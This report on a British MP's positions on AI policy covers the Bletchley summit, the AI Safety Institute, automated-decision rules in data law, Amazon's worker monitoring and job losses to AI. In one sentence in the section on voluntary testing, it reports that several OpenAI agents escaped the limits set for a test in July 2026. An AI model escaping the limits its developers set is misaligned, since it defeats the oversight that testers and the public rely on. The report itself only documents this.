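The governments of 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. The signatories included all four countries in Jones's letter, and Canada's innovation minister chaired a roundtable on global risks, according to The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network*. Donelan told Parliament that China had attended and signed, although sceptics had expected it to stay away or refuse to sign (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

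She was even prouder of an agreement on government-led testing of models before release, which she called a "game changer". The agreement was voluntary. It included Britain, the United States and Canada, but not China, which Jones had expected to be the hardest country to include.

Governments did not form a permanent club either. The UK government announced that they had backed a report on the science of frontier AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and that South Korea and France had agreed to host further summits. In May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their national safety institutes in a network, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*. China was not among them, and the network was not the single oversight body that Jones had hoped to see in Britain.

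Britain did get its own testing body, the AI Safety Institute. It had priority access to new supercomputing capacity, and its researchers could use machines in Bristol and Cambridge, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. On 1 April 2024 Donelan signed an agreement with the United States to develop a shared approach to evaluating models and carry out at least one joint test, she told the UK Parliament (2024). A partnership with Canada followed. By that May the institute had run its first pre-release tests on advanced systems, a minister told the UK Parliament.

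Much of this resembles what Jones asked for in April 2023, but there is no evidence that he caused it. Ministers announced the taskforce that became the institute in the same month as his letter, and others, including Greg Clark, were also pressing them to lead internationally.

His doubts about the G7 were partly justified. The Hiroshima process produced a draft code of conduct for AI developers just before the summit, as a commentary by the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted, but the code was voluntary and created no testing facilities. In the same week, the White House ordered companies developing models that could threaten national security to report their training runs and test results to the US government. This was closer to the oversight Jones wanted, but it depended on a presidential order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

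The following month, the Labour government declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit, as did the United States, and renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. According to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), this shift in British policy had major implications for AI safety worldwide. Jones, by then a Treasury minister, has made no known public statement on either decision.

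Testing before release remained voluntary. In June 2025 an MP asked whether the government would make it mandatory. Feryal Clark replied in July, in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament, that AI legislation was coming, but no such bill appeared. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped the limits the company had set for a test. The House of Commons science committee asked Narayan for an update that September in its letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

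## How did he want workers and consumers to be protected?

Jones wanted the law to limit the decisions that companies leave to computers, and wanted employers to consult workers before bringing in new technology. He also warned that Britain's training, tax and welfare systems were not ready for large job losses. He was most specific about consumers' complaints and mostly asked questions about jobs and tax.

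### Decisions that a computer makes alone

The rule at issue in the Commons on 17 April 2023 was article 22 of the UK's data protection law. It stopped organisations from relying on a computer alone to make a decision with a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, such as refusing a loan. Exceptions included cases where the person had given explicit consent or the decision was necessary for a contract, but even then the person could ask for a human to review the decision.

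The Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill would let companies automate most serious decisions, which the law had generally barred, provided that they told people and let them challenge the result. Tighter limits would remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

Julia Lopez, the minister who opened the debate, said Britain's use of data would determine whether it could grow an innovative economy with well-paid jobs, according to Streetguide's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023). Ministers could also point out that the bill kept the safeguards. Privacy World's *UK data protection law reform battle lines drawn* (2023) gave the example of someone refused a loan because an automated system had flagged a risk of fraud. That person could ask for human review, and the lender would have to reconsider if the decision proved unwarranted.

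Jones objected that the bill "puts the burden on a consumer", in the speech reproduced as *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023). Under the old rule, a company needed a reason to automate a serious decision. Under the new one it could go ahead, and the customer would have to notice that something had gone wrong and complain. He then worked through how long a complaint might take:

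1. The customer asks to see the data that the company holds about them, and waits up to two months.
2. The company takes up to two more months to say whether it will accept a complaint.
3. If it refuses, the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, has up to six months to decide whether the complaint should go ahead.
4. If the commissioner sides with the customer, the company has another month to hand over the data.
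5. The customer reads the data and complains to the company about what it did. If the company does not deal with this, the customer can go to the commissioner in month 14 at the earliest.
6. The commissioner has up to six months to resolve the complaint, which makes 20 months.

Jones told MPs that by the end of the fourth stage, nine months would have passed since the customer asked for the data, but the first four stages add up to 11 months. His total is also a worst case, in which the company resists at every stage and everyone uses all the time allowed. A customer who already had the relevant data could skip to the fifth stage and might finish in about nine months. A customer could also ask the company for a human review without involving the commissioner.

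Even so, nine months is a long time to wait for a loan, and the company would review its own decision. Jones thought the bill dealt with the past, and he expected the problem to grow as ChatGPT and similar systems took over customer service.

### Group actions and the influence of big tech

Jones proposed letting consumer bodies sue on behalf of everyone affected. He pointed out that they could already do this in other areas, such as consumer law, and that the European Union allowed it for breaches of data protection law. A body acting for thousands of borrowers might spend months fighting a lender when a single borrower would have little reason to. Jones answered the objection that this would encourage frivolous lawsuits by saying that groups such as Citizens Advice and Which? found these cases financially risky, so they sued only over clear and significant breaches. That is reassuring for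 companies, but it also means that group actions would not address many smaller breaches.

Jones suspected that ministers had listened too much to large technology companies while drafting the bill. He complained that it would let companies use people's data for research into their own products but give independent academics no right to social media companies' data for research into online harms. He also wanted customers to be able to take their data to a rival service, for instance from Twitter to Mastodon. His evidence of lobbying was thin, since he relied on press reports and on asking who stood to gain, and ministers shook their heads at the suggestion.

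Another omission concerned biometric data, such as faces, fingerprints and voices, which he said drove a lot of AI. His own forensic science bill had included a biometrics strategy. He took it out at a minister's insistence, after hearing that the government was drafting a wider biometrics bill, but that bill had not appeared.

### What Labour did with the same rule

The House of Lords held the data bill's second reading on 19 December 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill has second reading in the Lords* (2023). The bill lapsed because it had not passed when Parliament closed for the 2024 general election.

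Labour then passed its own Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, when Jones was a Treasury minister. The Act made much the same change to the rules on automated decisions, replacing article 22 with articles 22A to 22D, which allow most of these decisions subject to safeguards. People have the right to get information about the decision, put their side of the case, have a human intervene and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data still face tighter restrictions.

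Jones got part of what he had asked for. The Act gave ministers the power to make online platforms share data with independent researchers, and it required organisations to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days. It did not let consumer bodies bring data protection cases without individuals' authorisation, so the burden he had complained about remained largely where the Conservatives had intended. He made no known public comment on this.

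### Amazon's warehouses

Jones had been asking about automated management at work since at least November 2022, when the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) Committee, which he chaired, questioned Amazon as part of an inquiry into the labour market. Brian Palmer, Amazon's head of public policy for Europe, told Jones that the company's warehouse technology mostly monitored goods rather than people (Insurance Journal, 2023).

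According to GMB's *Amazon slammed for 'misleading' MPs over worker monitoring* (2022), Jones replied that Amazon had let an older constituent go because "the system said he wasn't being productive enough". GMB is a trade union with members at Amazon. The safety magazine SHP (2022) mentioned only a final warning. Jones then demanded a yes or no answer on whether Amazon tracked its warehouse workers' productivity, and Palmer said yes.

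Foxglove, a legal campaign group, later suggested that Palmer might have misled MPs, which Amazon strongly denied. Foxglove described disciplinary rules under which 30 minutes of idle time over a year could lead to a written warning, and more than two hours in one day meant dismissal. In a letter to Amazon on 10 January 2023, Jones acknowledged that most of Foxglove's evidence was about the United States and asked whether the same rules applied in Britain (BEIS Committee, *BEIS Select Committee inquiry*, 2023). He also asked for figures on injuries that kept staff off work for less than a week, which were not covered by the official data Amazon had cited. He wrote that the committee would call Amazon back if the answers were poor.

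Amazon's answers did not satisfy Jones. The committee told Amazon that it "remains deeply dissatisfied" with the company's failure to explain how it used CCTV and AI to track staff, as quoted in GMB's *MP's speak out Amazon's 'climate of distrust'*.

The BEIS Committee set out its findings in *Post-pandemic economic growth* in April 2023. Palmer had acknowledged that Amazon could fire a worker with three productivity flags, although the company later wrote that his answer was not fully correct. Amazon's algorithms helped to identify whose performance was a problem, but they did not make the decision to fire.

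Jones's argument about the data bill had a limit, because article 22 covered only decisions that a computer made alone. If a manager considers the software's flags and then dismisses someone, neither the old rule nor the new one applies, however much the manager relied on them. Keeping article 22 unchanged would therefore have done little for many of the workers Jones was worried about.

### Hiring, and what staff know

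At the same hearing in November 2022, Jones asked whether recruitment technology was as good for applicants as for employers (BEIS Committee, *Post-pandemic economic growth*, transcript, 2022). Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told him about software that analyses interviewees' facial movements to judge whether they are trustworthy. She doubted that it worked. The software also fell into a legal gap, because data protection law treated biometric data as sensitive when it was used to identify a person, but not when it was used to sort people by apparent emotion. Jones called this "horrifying".

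Laurence Turner of GMB described a survey of just over 1,500 members. About a third said surveillance at work harmed their mental health, as did close to half of those who knew an algorithm was involved in managing them. Only 4%, or about 60 people, knew for certain that their employer used algorithms in this way. That is a small group, and a union survey cannot show that the software caused the distress. The low figure still matters, because workers cannot challenge a system they do not know about.

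### What his committee recommended

The BEIS Committee did not want employers to resist AI. It thought that the technology could raise productivity and wages, and that surveillance might be justified if staff had agreed to its limits. But it asked the government for:

- a requirement on businesses to assess the effects of new workplace technology, possibly by amending the data bill;
- a right for workers to notice and consultation, in plain English, before an employer introduces technology that monitors them or significantly changes their work;
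- an enforceable code of practice on surveillance at work;
- a taskforce of enforcement bodies, with the Trades Union Congress, to consider whether more legislation was necessary.

The recommendations in the committee's report were far more concrete than anything Jones proposed in his own speeches on AI. They were not his alone, as six of the committee's eleven members were Conservatives. The committee agreed the report on 18 April, the day after he spoke on the data bill.

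The report also gives some support to his later claim, in the 22 May debate, that most regulators lacked the capacity to deal with AI. The Director of Labour Market Enforcement had told the committee that the three bodies enforcing workers' rights in areas such as the minimum wage were already stretched and had "limited expertise" in AI. The committee asked every regulator named in the white paper to report within three months on its capacity to deal with AI at work. The Director's evidence covered only three small bodies, and Jones did not cite it in the May debate, although he could have.

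When the UK government opened a consultation on workplace monitoring technology in July 2026, workers still had no specific right to be consulted about its use. The government's *Make Work Pay* (2026) asked whether new regulation was necessary. It cited a 2025 survey in which a third of organisations actively monitored employees' digital activity, although other estimates of workplace monitoring ranged from 20% to 85%. It also recognised the problem that Amazon's evidence had raised. If a manager's oversight is only token, the government wrote, a system meant to support decisions may in effect be making them.

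### The speech of 29 June 2023

Jones returned to these issues in the general debate on AI, where he said that too many employers put technology "upon workers" instead of developing it with them. Hansard records him warning of workplaces in which people feared surveillance and being "performance managed or even fired by an algorithm". He thought this was also bad for business, because owners need staff who want to use the new tools.

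He wanted workers to share in the gains from AI through better pay and fewer days at work, perhaps a four-day week. He also wanted workers who thought of new ways to use AI to get help protecting their ideas and starting their own businesses. Most of the speech was about what would happen if there was less work available.

The first difficulty was access to training. Jones said most people did not know where to find it and could not give up a job to take a degree. He asked how the state and business could provide free, relevant courses that workers were entitled to attend during working hours. That went further than the government's planned Lifelong Loan Entitlement, which his committee had called potentially "transformative". The scheme would let adults borrow the cost of up to four years' study, but the loan would not give them time off work.

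Jones's second concern was tax. If large American companies took over work that people in Britain had done, fewer people would pay tax and more would need benefits. Jones asked whether big tech would pay for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, or for public services, and answered, "Of course not." He did not propose a new tax on those companies.

He also argued that AI would affect people whom the welfare system was not designed to support. Someone on a low wage might just get by on universal credit, he said, but middle earners such as journalists, lawyers and public sector managers have mortgages or rents far higher than it would cover.

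Jones called these outcomes likely but gave no figures. His committee had cited a 2021 study that the government commissioned from the consultancy PwC. It estimated that around 7% of existing jobs faced a high probability of automation within five years, and just under 30% within 20 years. PwC also expected AI to create many jobs. Matt Warman, who opened the debate, accepted that there would be a "hump" to get over but was optimistic about the long run. Jones agreed that new jobs would come but was more worried about whether people could move into them in time.

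### "Not about legislation and regulation"

Jones's remark that government's role was "not about legislation and regulation" but about services and welfare need not conflict with his demand for new law on 22 May. A law can stop an employer from using dangerous software, but people who lose their jobs would still need help with costs such as their mortgage.

Greg Clark, who spoke next, evidently did not think Jones had changed his mind. He agreed with Jones that there was time for regulation, "but not much time".

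Even so, Jones drew the distinction too sharply. He had complained moments earlier about dismissal by algorithm, which is a matter for employment law. Legislation would probably also be needed to entitle workers to training at work. His committee had asked for new legal rights for workers only two months before.

Scully's reply addressed little of this. He noted that the House had heard from Jones about "the risk to workers", according to Parallel Parliament, and mentioned investment in skills as part of the government's AI strategy. He then discussed the health service, virtual assistants, the white paper and the coming summit. He did not say what a lawyer or journalist who lost a job to AI should live on, who would pay for retraining, or how the government would replace lost income tax.

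### The lecture of November 2026

Jones put figures on the problem more than three years later, outside Parliament. On 30 November 2026 he gave the John P Mackintosh Memorial Lecture in Haddington, Scotland, published in abridged form as *A modern Britain* (2026). He cited estimates from the Windfall Trust, a non-profit organisation concerned with the economic effects of AI:

- AI agents, doing work that people would normally do, could affect between one and seven million workers in the UK, depending on how quickly businesses adopt them;
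- the government could lose up to £50 billion in tax from workers;
- it could have to spend up to £20 billion more on welfare.

Jones added the last two together and said the total, £70 billion, was more than Britain spent on defence in 2025/26. That figure is the top of a very wide range. Seven million is about a fifth of UK workers, and one million would be much more manageable. He also did not say over what period the losses would occur.

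"Affected" does not necessarily mean unemployed. If the £20 billion covers the seven million workers, it comes to less than £3,000 each, well below a year's basic universal credit for a single adult. The estimate presumably allows for many of the workers finding other jobs, taking a pay cut or not qualifying for benefits.

The Business and Trade Committee, the successor to Jones's old committee, heard little evidence of losses on this scale. As it finished taking evidence on AI, the economist Carl-Benedikt Frey told it that he was not seeing much effect on the labour market apart from certain pockets, such as translation. Frey's evidence does not refute a forecast about future adoption, but it does mean that Jones was still describing a risk.

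As in 2023, Jones argued that Britain could either shape AI or be shaped by it, and he feared that wealth would flow to American companies. But he now thought that some businesses were considering laying off people with 10 to 15 years' experience and replacing them with younger, cheaper staff who were better at using AI. He was also more pessimistic about public finances. Labour had long relied on growing the economy, taxing the proceeds and spending them on public services. Jones, who had overseen public spending for more than a year, asked what would happen if growth no longer reached workers or the Treasury.

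By then, the government had set up a Future of Work Unit to study how AI was changing jobs. A minister described the unit to the Lords, as reported in Westminster Brief's *AI labour market changes*. Studying the problem is a start, but it does not provide the free training that Jones wanted in 2023.

Jones said government should make the AI transition "pro-worker, not anti-worker", and rejected both turning AI off and leaving it to the market. He wanted Britain to create its own AI businesses so that it could tax more of the profits. In the published text he did not propose a particular tax, a change to universal credit or a new right at work. He also set aside the safety and human oversight of AI, which he expected to become a major political debate in 2027.
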